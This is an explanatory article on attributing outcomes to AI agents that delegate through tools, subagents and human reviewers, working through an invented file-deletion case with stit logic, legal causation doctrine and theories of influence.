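# Attributing outcomes to AI agents that act through tools and other agents

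## What is being asked when an AI system acts through others?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually by calling tools. A tool is software that does one job on request, such as running a search, deleting a file or making a payment. Many AI agents also hand work to other AI agents. The agent that splits up a task is the orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are subagents. A person's request may therefore pass through a delegation chain, a sequence of several agents, several tools and sometimes a second person, before anything happens in the world. When the result is bad, people want to know which link in the chain did it. Logicians, philosophers of action, computer scientists and lawyers have all studied this problem, mostly with humans in mind, and they often disagree because they are asking different questions.

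### The storage case

The storage case is an invented example small enough to work through completely. A company is running out of disk space and asks an orchestrator, A, to free some. A writes a brief for a subagent, B. The brief can be broad (remove every file that nobody has opened for a year) or narrow (remove the temporary files in one folder). B lists files to delete and may or may not check the list against a register of records the company must keep. A human reviewer, H, then approves or rejects the list. A deletion tool, T, deletes every file on any approved list it receives. Some customer records that the company must keep have not been opened for a year, so the broad brief covers them, but checking the register would take them off the list.

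| A's brief | B | H | What T deletes | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Skips | Approves | All old files | Lost |
| Broad | Skips | Rejects | Nothing | Survive |
| Broad | Checks | Approves | Old files except the records | Survive |
| Broad | Checks | Rejects | Nothing | Survive |
| Narrow | Skips | Approves | Temporary files | Survive |
| Narrow | Skips | Rejects | Nothing | Survive |
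| Narrow | Checks | Approves | Temporary files | Survive |
| Narrow | Checks | Rejects | Nothing | Survive |

The first row describes what actually happens. The case specifies what each party could do and what would have resulted, but not what any of them knew or intended.

Two variants will also be useful. In the rescue variant, endangered records survive only if B flags them and H then confirms the flag, but B does not flag them and H does not confirm. In the duplicate variant, two subagents each delete the same records, and either deletion alone would have destroyed them.

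### How a delegation chain is built

Real systems have a similar structure. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers hard research questions by searching the web. At each step, the orchestrator model draws a thought and an action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's question and everything that has happened so far. The action may be an ordinary tool call (a web search, a visit to a page, a search for academic papers or a piece of Python code) or `call_sub_agent(b)`, where b is a written brief. That call starts a second run that depends only on b, so the subagent has no access to the orchestrator's earlier work. The subagent makes its own tool calls and finishes with a report, r. The orchestrator receives only r, not the searches and reasoning behind it.

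How well a subagent works depends heavily on its brief. Lan and colleagues report that when the brief held only a simple instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or reinvestigate what the orchestrator had already confirmed. Their orchestrator therefore has to explain why the subtask matters, what it has established so far and which directions it has ruled out. Subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion, because the orchestrator could not otherwise distinguish real findings from invented ones. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without subagents, 50.0 when it could call them but had no guidance on how, and 57.7 with the full instructions. Those instructions covered more than briefing, so better briefs may account for only part of the gain.

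SearchSwarm is a short chain. Its subagents cannot call subagents of their own, its tools only fetch and compute, and there is no human reviewer partway along. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain, from user to agent to skill (a packaged procedure, sometimes from a third party) to tool to outside service, possibly with a human approval step along the way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's delegation, so an investigator cannot tell who started the task.

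An orchestrator can also choose how broad a brief to give a subagent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for an orchestrator to narrow each request to the concrete output it needs next, and to divide coding work so that no two subagents write to the same files. (A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools.) The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a manual for Anthropic's coding agent, says every brief should list the files the subagent may use, the actions it may take, and when it should stop and report uncertainty. It also says, "Never delegate 'fix everything'." People presumably write such rules because orchestrators will otherwise send vague briefs.

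An orchestrator may decide more than the wording. In the system that *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes, the orchestrator sets the subagent's role, its background notes, the files it works on and even how capable a model it runs on. Subagents often inherit permissions as well. Under the delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, they inherit the orchestrator's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, some of the parent agent's permission modes override the subagent's own mode. B's access to the customer records in the storage case may therefore result from how A was running or how someone set A up.

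### Five questions in one

Suppose the company's director asks who deleted the customer records. The director could mean any of five things.

The director may want to know who caused the loss. Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without a given person's act. In the storage case, A's broad brief, B's skipped check and H's approval all pass, because the records would have survived if any one of them had been absent. T's deletion and the company's original request also pass, though nobody would consider the request at fault. The test is also known to fail when either of two acts would have been enough to produce the outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two hunters who independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so under the "but for"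 test nobody caused the death. The duplicate variant has the same structure.

Or the director may be asking who brought the loss about by choice. This seems to exclude T, because T had no alternative. A had one and chose badly, but B's check or H's rejection could still have saved the records. H chose last, after the broad brief and the skipped check, and H's approval decided the outcome. One could conclude that H brought about the loss while A and B only made it possible, though one could also think that this places far too little blame on A and B.

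One question is who could have prevented the outcome. In the storage case, any of the three could have done so alone, A by briefing narrowly, B by checking, or H by rejecting. In the rescue variant, B and H could have guaranteed the rescue only together, because B had to flag the records and H then had to confirm the flag.

Blame requires more than any of this. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) lists conditions that together suffice for moral responsibility. The agent has direct control over the act, is aware of what it is doing and of the act's moral significance, can feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation, and did not acquire its motives through manipulation that bypassed its reasoning. For the agent to be blameworthy, the act must also be wrong and must manifest ill will, indifference or lack of concern. Blomberg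 allows that some of the conditions may not be necessary. Still, they show that the director would have to find out whether H had any way of knowing that the list included protected records, and whether B skipped the check out of carelessness or because the brief gave it no reason to think that a register existed.

Finally, the director, or more likely a customer's lawyer, may want to know who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to answer for the harm or repair it. That person may not appear in the table at all. *Causation in the Law* explains that courts can hold an employer responsible for the wrongs of employees, and a person responsible for what an animal or machine in that person's control has done, whether or not the employer or owner helped cause the harm. In the storage case, the company might have to compensate its customers even if nobody there did anything wrong.

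A person can also be a "but for" cause of a death without being guilty of causing it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, discusses the case of a man named Hughes, who had no licence or insurance. He was driving carefully and within the speed limit when an oncoming car swerved onto his side of the road. The other driver, who was overtired and high on heroin, died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while unlicensed and uninsured. The Court of Appeal thought it enough that the accident would not have happened if he had not been on the road. The Supreme Court disagreed and required something in the manner of his driving that was open to proper criticism.

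### The accordion effect

In ordinary speech, people slide between these questions partly because they can describe the same action more or less broadly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect in a 1965 essay. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) gives the standard example. Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed Paul. Like an accordion, the description can stretch to include more of the consequences or shrink back to the movement of a hand.

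In the storage case, the accordion stretches easily from H's click to the deletion. H clicked a button that set off the deletion tool, T, so we can say that H deleted the customer records, and nobody objects that T really deleted them. It is harder to say that A deleted them by writing a brief, because the accordion would have to stretch across B's decision to skip the check and H's decision to approve.

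Philosophers disagree about whether the accordion effect can extend through another person's actions. Davidson's version, as Fockner reports it, is that an agent causes what the agent's actions cause, which seems to put no limit on who else may be in between. Feinberg's version requires a specific verb that includes the consequence in the act, as "kill" includes causing death, and there is often no such verb when one person acts through another. For example, causing someone to move a finger is not the same as moving that person's finger, though this may only be a fact about verbs. Fockner thinks the two versions differ only in direction, with Davidson building long descriptions from short ones and Feinberg breaking long ones down to find the causation they contain.

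A more substantial reason for stopping the accordion at another agent comes from the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and Glanville Williams, who held that a later act that is free, deliberate and informed takes over responsibility for what follows. The idea is that if B's own will governs an act, the act cannot also be A's doing. In *Kennedy*, a case discussed in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the House of Lords applied this principle to a drug user who had injected himself. It held that the defendant had not caused the injection, because the user's choice was voluntary and informed. In the storage case, the doctrine would make H responsible for the loss if H's approval was informed, which is doubtful if H saw only a long list of file names.

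Feinberg rejected the doctrine. He saw nothing mysterious in causing another person's voluntary act, and he held that the more expectable the act is, the less it breaks the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* tests his view on the case of Wallace, who poured acid over a sleeping former lover. After many months of constant pain, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors lawfully provided it. Although he and the doctors made their decisions deliberately, the article argues that his death was still attributable to Wallace, because only how badly she had damaged his life explains why he wanted to die. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder. On Feinberg's principle, the storage case depends partly on how often reviewers at this company approve the lists they are given, which the table does not record. If they approve almost every list,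 H's approval was expectable and does little to break the connection between A and the loss.

Blomberg goes further, using two cases. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, with a 0.8 probability of success. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will then freely decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases, since he made a bodily movement in order to bring about the death and it worked in roughly the way he foresaw. He argues that Omar is fully blameworthy too, and that the two don't have to divide a fixed quantity of blame. Blomberg also grants that "Stringer killed Mouzone" may be false in the second case, so Stringer can be fully blameworthy for the death even if the accordion effect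 doesn't extend his action to include the killing.

The argument assumes that people can be blameworthy for outcomes and not just for what they try to do, which some philosophers deny. It also depends on Stringer's intention, whereas A, as far as anyone knows, did not intend to destroy customer records. Blomberg says only that reckless or negligent agents can plausibly be blameworthy to a lesser degree.

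Both sides have human intermediaries in mind. According to *Causation in the Law*, criminal courts treat a killer who sets a spring-gun as having killed directly, and they treat someone who works through a drugged or deceived person the same way. They reserve the indirect category for cases where the intermediary is a person with working agency. So is B more like the spring-gun or more like Omar?

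### Choices without minds

Formal tests of agency can be applied to the storage case without a theory of machine minds. A logic such as stit (short for "sees to it that") requires information about which options each agent had, the order in which they chose, and what would have followed from each combination of choices. The table contains all of this information, and it would be the same if B were a human clerk.

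The tests do assume that both options were open, so that B, given the same brief, might have checked or might have skipped the check. Current systems meet this condition rather literally. Lan and colleagues ran their model at a temperature of 0.85, which leaves some randomness in its actions, so the same brief can lead to different behaviour on different runs. One may doubt that a sampled action is a choice in any richer sense, since a coin can also land two ways, but the logic works the same whether or not it is. T is a harder case, because a party with a single option may not count as an agent at all. These methods also cannot establish blame, because a list of options does not show whether B was aware of what it was doing.

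## When does an agent see to it that something happens?

In 1988 the logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed describing actions by their results. They paraphrase "Queequeg struck home with his harpoon" as "Queequeg sees to it that Queequeg struck home with his harpoon". If the paraphrase works, the original sentence describes something Queequeg did. A family of logics takes its name, stit, from their phrase "sees to it that". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces their idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote around 1100 that to do anything is to make something be so or make something not be so.

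In 1969, Brian Chellas gave the first precise account of when such sentences are true. On his account, an agent sees to it that something is so if it is so in every possible world under the agent's control or responsive to the agent's action. Belnap complained that Chellas never explained what this control was, and stit theory replaces it with choices between possible futures. In *Independent agents in branching time*, Troquard (2007) treats anything that makes choices over time as an agent, even a process that chooses at random, so A and B in the storage case qualify.

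### Moments, histories and choices

Stit theory starts with moments. Every moment has a single past but may have several possible futures, so the moments form a tree. A history is one complete path through the tree, which is to say one way for everything to turn out. The storage case has eight histories, one for each row of the table in the previous section:

```
A --broad---> B --skips---> H --approves--> h1     lost
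|             |             +--rejects----> h2     survive
|             +--checks---> H --approves--> h3     survive
|                           +--rejects----> h4     survive
+--narrow---> B and H choose as above ----> h5-h8  survive
```

All eight histories pass through the moment when A writes the brief. Four remain (h1 to h4) after A writes a broad brief, and two remain after B skips the check.

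While B is still deciding, the sentence "the records will be lost" is true on h1 and false on h2, h3 and h4, so the moment alone does not determine whether it is true. Stit logicians therefore evaluate each sentence at a pair, m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it. A sentence is settled at m if it is true on every history through m. The loss is settled only once H approves.

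An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping groups. After the broad brief, B's choices are {h1, h2} (skip) and {h3, h4} (check). A choice rules out some histories but usually leaves more than one. An agent with nothing to decide has a single "vacuous" choice, which contains every history through the moment.

Two rules limit what counts as a choice. First, no agent can choose now between histories that separate only later. A cannot pick h1 over h2 when writing the brief, because those histories do not separate until H decides.

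The other rule is independence of agents. When several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must be possible, meaning that at least one history belongs to all the choices in the combination. Lorini (2013) explains in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* that the choices of some agents can never deprive another agent of a choice. *Logics of agency* (2018), a lecture course from the EASSS summer school, has an example based on *Moby-Dick*. Ishmael is on the wharf and can stay or walk away. At the same moment, Queequeg can either do nothing or knock him out and drag him onto the ship. Each of the four combinations has a history, including the one in which Ishmael chooses to walk away and Queequeg drags him aboard.

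Independence applies only to simultaneous choices. An earlier choice can limit a later one. For example, if A writes a narrow brief, H can no longer destroy the customer records. In the storage case the agents take turns, so independence holds automatically.

### Three definitions

The simplest operator is Chellas stit. Agent a sees to it that φ, at m/h, if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice that a makes at m/h. In other words, a's choice guarantees φ whatever anyone else does. (Chellas's own operator was slightly different, since it looked back to a choice at the previous time.)

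Under this definition, every agent sees to it that every tautology is true. "The records will be lost or they will not" is true on all histories, so it is true on all the histories in any agent's choice. The same goes for anything already settled. In *Seeing to it that*, course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, a student must choose between slacking and studying when it will rain either way. Under Chellas stit, the student sees to it that it rains. Chellas's original operator has the same feature, and Chellas (1992) conceded in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* that it was "difficult to believe" that agents are accountable for what had to happen anyway.

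Deliberative stit removes these cases. It keeps the positive condition, that a's choice guarantees φ, and adds a negative condition, that φ is false on at least one history through m. The student then no longer counts as seeing to the rain, and nobody sees to a tautology. Franz von Kutschera had the idea in 1986, and *The deliberative stit* (Horty and Belnap, 1995) developed it.

An odd side effect of the negative condition is that an agent can see to a whole without seeing to each of its parts. When H approves the list, H sees to it that *the company asked for disk space and the records will be lost*, because H could have made that combination false. But H does not see to it that the company asked for disk space, which was settled long before. Chellas's own operator does not allow this, which he counted as a virtue. The side effect seems a minor drawback, since otherwise H would be responsible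 for the company's request.

Achievement stit, Belnap and Perloff's original operator, attributes a present outcome to an earlier choice. To compare what is happening at the same time on different histories, it groups moments into instants, each containing one moment from every history. At m/h, agent a has seen to it that φ if a's choice at some earlier "witness" moment w guaranteed that φ would be true at the present instant, and if φ is false at that instant on some other history through w.

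The three operators give different answers about the storage case. The table follows h1, the history on which the records are lost.

| Claim | When it is evaluated | Chellas | Deliberative | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sees to it that the records will be lost | As A writes the brief | False | False | False |
| H sees to it that the records will be lost | As H approves | True | True | False |
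| H sees to it that the records are lost | After the deletion | True | False | True |
| A sees to it that the records are lost | After the deletion | True | False | False |
| A sees to it that the records are lost or not lost | At any moment | True | False | False |

After the deletion, Chellas stit is true of everyone, even people who have never heard of the company, because the loss is already settled. It therefore cannot be used on its own to identify who did something. Deliberative stit is true of nobody at that point, but this does not clear H, because an investigator has to apply the test at the moment when H was choosing. The definition of achievement stit already refers to an earlier moment of choice, called the witness, which here is the moment of H's approval.

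### What an agent can do

If seeing to a result means making a choice that guarantees it, an agent can see to a result when such a choice is available. In symbols, a can see to it that φ if ◇[a stit: φ], where ◇ means "on at least one history through this moment". After a broad brief, B can see to it that the records survive, because checking leads only to h3 and h4, but B can't see to it that they are lost, because skipping the check could still lead to h2.

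This definition was partly a response to the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who argued in 1975 that ability is not a kind of possibility at all. If being able to do something only required a possible situation in which I do it, a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime would have the ability to hit it, since whatever actually happens is possible. Kenny also pointed out that if "p or q" is possible, then p is possible or q is possible. Ability doesn't follow this rule. Someone drawing from a shuffled pack is able to draw a card that is red or black, but is not able to draw a red one or able to draw a black one.

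Mark Brown answered in 1988 that ability requires more than one possible success. There must be a set of relevant possible situations in all of which the agent succeeds. *Multi-modal and conditional views* (Mandelkern 2024) quotes Brown as saying that being able to hit the bullseye means that success is at least reliable.

Horty and Belnap kept the ordinary notion of possibility and used stit to define ability as the possibility of seeing to it that something happens. The player's choice is to throw, and the histories in that choice include many misses. So even on the history where the dart hits the bullseye, the player has not seen to it that the dart hits, and the hit is no evidence of ability. Similarly, drawing a card guarantees that the card is red or black, but not that it is red or that it is black. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and success*, treats Brown's view and Horty and Belnap's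 as equivalent, since both require an option that leads to success in every case.

Both accounts are very demanding. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities treats it as natural that she was still able to make it. Under stit she was not, because no stroke available to her guaranteed the result. Broersen (2009) states the problem in *Making strategies more explicit (but not too much)*: "Apparently I cannot open that door", because someone might be holding it shut. He suggests judging abilities on the assumption of normal circumstances. Another option, which the encyclopedia attributes to Jaster (2020), is to require success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent intends to succeed. That would distinguish the golfer from the lucky darts player, though someone has to decide what proportion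 is high enough.

There may be no sharp line here. Schwarz's *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* discusses a mediocre darts player. It sounds wrong to say that she is able to hit the bullseye on her next throw, and also wrong to say that she isn't. Under stit she is unable, and so is a champion who occasionally misses.

For AI agents, the answer also depends on what counts as the choice. A subagent that samples its output at random might solve a certain problem in nineteen runs out of twenty. If its choice is to attempt the problem, it is never able to see to it that the problem is solved. If its choice is the exact output it samples, it is able to, because one of the outputs available to it guarantees the solution. The darts player could likewise claim to have chosen one exact motion of the arm. Not knowing which motion would work doesn't defeat this claim, because knowledge plays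 no part in basic stit. Whoever draws the tree has to decide how finely to divide the options, and this decision can change the verdict.

### Results that take several moves

Sometimes a series of choices guarantees a result that no single choice does. A strategy assigns a choice to each of a set of moments, and it admits the histories compatible with all those choices. John Horty's definition of strategic ability requires a strategy for which the result, φ, is true on every history it admits.

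Troquard gives an example with six histories and one agent. The agent first chooses between {h1, h2, h3} and {h4, h5, h6}. The result never comes about on h1 or h4, so neither choice guarantees it. But the agent can choose {h4, h5, h6} and later narrow this to {h5, h6}. The result comes about on both h5 and h6, so the agent has the strategic ability to bring it about.

Suppose one agent did both B's job and H's in the storage case. After a broad brief, skipping the check would not guarantee the loss, but the strategy of skipping the check and then approving the list would.

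An agent's available strategies are easier to establish than the one it is following. H might have a policy of approving every list, or of approving only lists that B has not checked. Both policies lead to h1 after a broad brief and a skipped check. Troquard notes that because strategies can overlap like this, a history alone does not determine which strategy to evaluate. Broersen deals with this by evaluating sentences at a state, a history and the strategies that all the agents are currently following. When someone investigates a real loss, a record of one run may therefore not be enough to identify the policy an agent was following.

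Computer scientists often use two related logics. Marc Pauly's coalition logic describes what a group of agents can guarantee with one joint move. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed to verify computer systems, describes what a group can guarantee with a strategy over time. According to ATL, in the storage case at the outset, A, B and H together can guarantee the loss, no two of them can, and any one of them can guarantee that the records survive.

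Troquard shows how to translate both logics into versions of stit. They are still not interchangeable with stit. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) point out in *Action Theories* that coalition logic and ATL cover only potential action, while stit also covers actual action. A company designing a deletion system wants to know what its agents could do, and after the records are gone it also wants to know what they did.

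Stit's extra detail makes it computationally harder to reason with. According to EASSS, deciding whether a formula about individual choices can be true in some model is NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it in exponential time. For formulas about the strategies of groups, no algorithm can decide the question in every case. These limits don't matter for an example with eight histories, which a person can check by hand.

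### The last free choice

H's approval satisfies the deliberative test, and nothing that A or B did satisfies it. The same pattern holds whenever agents take turns, each choice leads to one definite next moment, and the outcome is open at the start (it happens on some histories and not on others). If the outcome happens, there must be a last moment at which it was still open. The agent who chooses at that moment sees to the outcome, because the choice makes it certain and it was avoidable until then. Earlier choices fail the positive condition because they lead to moments at which the outcome is still open. Later actions fail the negative condition because the outcome is already settled, so T does not see to the loss either, whether or not it counts as an agent.

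So by giving a broad brief, A sees to it only that the loss remains possible at the next moment, not that it happens. A narrow brief would have ruled out the loss. B then sees to it that the result depends on H, since a check would have saved the records whatever H decided.

Stit can also describe A's and B's omissions. According to *Seeing to it that*, an agent refrains from seeing to something if it does not see to it but could have. With deliberative stit, refraining is equivalent to seeing to it that one does not see to it. The student in the earlier example cannot make it rain, so does not refrain from making it rain. A, B and H could each have guaranteed the records' survival but did not, so all three refrained.

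Stit attributes the loss to H alone, which may be a merit. The answer is clear because only H's approval settled the loss, whereas the "but for" test gives too many answers. This attribution also resembles Hart and Honoré's view that a person whose later act is free and informed takes over responsibility, although stit does not require the act to be informed.

Stit also handles the duplicate variant, in which two subagents delete the same records. If they choose at the same moment, each sees to the loss, because each deletion guarantees it whatever the other does, and the records would have survived if neither had acted. The "but for" test, by contrast, implies that neither caused the loss. If one subagent acts a minute before the other, only the earlier one sees to the loss, which seems right because the later one has nothing left to delete.

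In other cases, the dependence on timing is harder to accept. Suppose B and H act at the same moment, with H approving in advance whatever list B is about to submit. B's skipping the check does not guarantee the loss, because H might reject the list, and H's approval does not guarantee it either, because B might check. No individual sees to the loss, and only the two together guarantee it, even though B and H have made the same mistakes as before.

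Making an outcome very likely doesn't count as seeing to it under stit either. If H approves 999 lists out of every 1,000, A's broad brief and B's skipped check together make the loss almost certain, but they don't guarantee it. Because H could have rejected the list, A did not see to the loss under stit. On Feinberg's view of causation, such a predictable approval would do little to weaken A's causal connection to the loss.

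The same strictness can also imply that H did not see to the loss. Suppose that the deletion tool, T, randomly fails once in every 1,000 runs. H's approval then no longer guarantees the loss, because in some histories H approves the list and the records survive. Even if T works and deletes the records, nobody has seen to it that they are lost. This is the golfer's problem again, and it would arise with almost any real software. Under Broersen's suggestion of assuming normal circumstances, H alone would have seen to the loss, but only if a working tool counts as a normal circumstance and H's routine approval does not. If H's approval also counts as normal, A and B might have seen to the loss too.

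The verdict is also easy to manipulate. A company could add a second reviewer after H, with the power to reject any list but no time to read one. If the second reviewer approved the list, that reviewer would have seen to the loss instead of H, even though H's decision would be the same. The company could shift the verdict away from the second reviewer in the same way, by adding a third.

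## Can one agent see to it that another acts?

People often describe delegation as one agent getting another to do something, as when a manager has a clerk send a letter. The obvious way to express this in stit is to nest one claim inside another, as in "a sees to it that b sees to it that Q", written [a stit: [b stit: Q]], where Q is any result. If such claims could be true, A might have seen to it that B skipped the check and that H approved the list, and the loss would not have to be attributed to H alone.

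*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) proves that one agent cannot see to it that a different agent sees to something. Chellas learned of the result from a letter that Belnap sent in 1990 and found it disappointing. It seemed bizarre to him to deny that this was possible.

### The proof

The proof uses achievement stit, in which an agent has seen to a result if the agent's earlier choice guaranteed it when it was still avoidable. Suppose that a has seen to it that b has seen to it that Q, and let w be the moment of a's choice.

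1. What a achieved was avoidable at w. So there is another history through w, the counter-history, on which b has not seen to Q.
2. By independence of agents, any combination of choices at w is possible. So there is also a mixed history, on which a chooses at w as a actually did and b chooses at w as on the counter-history.
3. On the mixed history, b has seen to Q, because a's actual choice guarantees that b does.
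4. The choice by which b saw to Q cannot have come after w. If a's choice at w guarantees that b sees to Q, it guarantees Q. Q was then unavoidable from that point on, and nobody can see to something unavoidable.
5. So b's choice came at w or earlier. But up to and including w, b chooses in the same way on the mixed history as on the counter-history. Therefore b has seen to Q on the counter-history too, which contradicts step 1.

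Step 2 depends on independence. Steps 4 and 5 depend on the rule that no agent can choose now between histories that separate only later. Because of this rule, all histories through any given moment after w belong to the same choice by a at w, and before w, b cannot have chosen between the mixed history and the counter-history.

Chellas suggested that logicians should reconsider and perhaps drop independence if it led to the result. Dropping it would not help much with delegation, in which one agent usually acts before the other.

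### When the second agent acts later

Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, prove the corresponding result for an agent i who acts now and an agent j who acts at the next moment. They refute [i stit]X[j dstit]φ, the claim that i's choice guarantees that j will deliberatively see to φ. Here X means "at the next moment" and "dstit" stands for deliberative stit.

Suppose i sees to it that j will deliberatively see to φ. Several histories still run together through the next moment, when j has to choose, and i cannot choose between them now. If i's choice guarantees that j will see to φ on one of these histories, it guarantees this on all of them, so φ is true on all of them. But j deliberatively sees to φ only if φ is false on at least one history through that moment, so the supposition leads to a contradiction.

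The argument relies on the rule about histories that separate later and on the negative condition in deliberative stit, but not on independence. In the storage case, A's broad brief leads to a moment at which B can skip the check or carry it out. If the brief had guaranteed that B would skip the check, there would have been no history on which B carried it out, so B would not have deliberatively seen to skipping it.

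Using Chellas stit for j avoids the contradiction, because Chellas stit has no negative condition. The nested claim could then be true, but only when φ was already inevitable by the time j acted. An orchestrator could "see to it that a subagent sees to" a deletion in this sense by leaving the subagent no other option, but that is not what people usually mean by delegating a decision.

An agent can guarantee that another agent does not do something, although it cannot guarantee that another agent does something it could have avoided. In one of Belnap and Perloff's examples from *The Three Musketeers*, a count has Madame Bonacieux kidnapped and so sees to it that she does not keep a rendezvous. The formula [a stit: ¬[b stit: Q]] is therefore consistent. A could likewise have given H a brief so narrow that nothing H did could have destroyed the customer records.

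### Obligations, forced choices and probabilities

Belnap and Perloff agree that people truthfully say things like "Queen Anne saw to it that d'Artagnan retrieved her diamond tags". They conclude that such sentences mean something other than a nested stit and offer three replacements.

The Queen's order guarantees that d'Artagnan is obliged to retrieve the tags, but not that he will. The corresponding formula is [a stit: Obligated: [b stit: Q]]. They hold that the point of an order is to create an obligation, and reject the more common view that it is to get people to do things. An orchestrator does something similar when it tells a subagent to cite a source for every conclusion. Whether software can have obligations is debatable, but an answer without sources can at least count as a failure under the system's rules.

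Prohibitions work the same way. An orchestrator that tells a subagent not to write to the archive folder has prohibited the act, but the subagent can still do it. If the orchestrator instead removes the subagent's permission to write to the folder, it has prevented the act.

In the storage case, A's broad brief obliged B to list every old file, but it did not oblige B to skip the check. On the obligation reading, A saw to it that B produced the long list but not that B skipped the check. Also, an obligation can go unfulfilled, so this reading cannot show that A contributed to anything B did.

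One agent can also force another to choose between two actions. Cardinal Richelieu cannot guarantee that M. Bonacieux will agree to spy on his wife, but he can guarantee that Bonacieux will either agree or go back to his cell. The formula is [a stit: ([b stit: Q1] ∨ [b stit: Q2])], where ∨ means "or". It can be true even though neither [a stit: [b stit: Q1]] nor [a stit: [b stit: Q2]] can be, because b can still avoid either result by choosing the other. An orchestrator could force a choice by allowing a subagent only two answers, "delete" and "escalate", and having the software prompt the subagent until it gives one.

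By skipping the check, B forces H to choose between approving the list, which destroys the records, and rejecting it, which saves them but frees no disk space. So B sees to it that H either sees to the loss or sees to the records' survival. A's broad brief is more complicated, since it leaves B to choose between saving the records and forcing that choice on H. Belnap and Perloff describe a similar but crueller case, in which Bonacieux can escape the choice between spying and prison only by facing the executioner. The fact that B forced the choice doesn't explain why H approved the list.

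The last replacement uses probability. In the novel, the maid Kitty cannot guarantee that d'Artagnan will seduce her, but her behaviour can make it highly probable. Similarly, an orchestrator might know that a subagent usually skips optional checks when its brief stresses speed. By writing such a brief, it sees to it that the subagent will very probably skip them.

Belnap and Perloff keep probability separate from stit. "Sees to it that" still means a guarantee, but what the agent guarantees is that an outcome is highly probable. They mean objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone knows. A language model that samples its output comes fairly close to having these, because its weights and input determine the chance of each possible next word, whereas for H we have only a record of past approvals.

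Suppose that B skips the check in 95 percent of runs after a broad brief, and that H approves 999 of every 1,000 unchecked lists. A's broad brief makes the loss about 95 percent probable, while a narrow brief would have made it impossible. This fits the common intuition that A had a lot to do with the loss. But the probability of the final result falls as the chain gets longer. If each of ten agents in a row has a 90 percent chance of doing what the previous one wants, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35 percent, so the agent that starts the chain makes the next agent's act highly probable but not the final result.

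### Influence

The probability reading leaves out why the second agent acts as it does, which Lorini and Sartor try to include. They start from the philosopher G.E. Moore's view that people act freely if they would have acted otherwise had they chosen to. On this view, an outside cause can determine a voluntary choice. Lorini and Sartor define influence as changing another agent's options, or the rewards attached to them, so that the agent prefers a different option.

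At every moment, each agent has at least one "rational" choice. This only means a choice that fits the agent's own preferences, which may be foolish or wicked. The operator [j rdstit]φ means that *if* j's current choice is rational, j deliberatively sees to φ. They then define influence as follows:

[i infl j]φ = [i stit]X[j rdstit]φ

In other words, i's choice guarantees that j will see to φ at the next moment if j follows its preferences.

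In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. Agent 2 likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. Agent 1 eats the apple, which leaves agent 2 with the banana and the pear. Agent 2 could eat either one but prefers the banana, so agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to eat the banana. This is not a contradiction, because agent 2 could still have eaten the pear, and that possible history satisfies the negative condition.

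By this definition, influence does not have to succeed. If agent 2 eats the pear despite preferring the banana, agent 1 still influenced agent 2 to eat the banana. To trace a result back to agent 1, one must therefore also show that agent 2 did what it preferred.

Influence can also be redundant. If a subagent would run the tests whatever its brief said, an orchestrator that asks for tests still counts as influencing it to run them. Lorini and Sartor therefore define strong influence, [i sinfl j]φ, which adds the condition ¬□X[j rstit]φ. Here □ means "on every history through this moment", and [j rstit]φ is like [j rdstit]φ but without the negative condition. The added condition rules out cases in which j's preferences would have led to φ whatever i had done. The orchestrator's request is therefore not strong influence. Agent 1 does strongly influence agent 2 by taking the apple, because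 agent 2 would otherwise have eaten it.

The definition allows chains of influence:

[i infl j][j infl k]φ ↔ [i infl j]X[k rdstit]φ

The left side means that i influences j to influence k to see to φ. The right side means that i influences j to make sure that k will see to φ if k follows its preferences at the next moment. The two sides are equivalent because seeing to it that one sees to something is the same as seeing to it. Each further agent in a chain adds another condition, so here j must follow its preferences, and then k must follow its own.

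### Who influenced whom in the storage case?

A influenced B to influence H to destroy the records only if B, after receiving a broad brief, preferred skipping the check to carrying it out, and H preferred approving an unchecked list to rejecting it.

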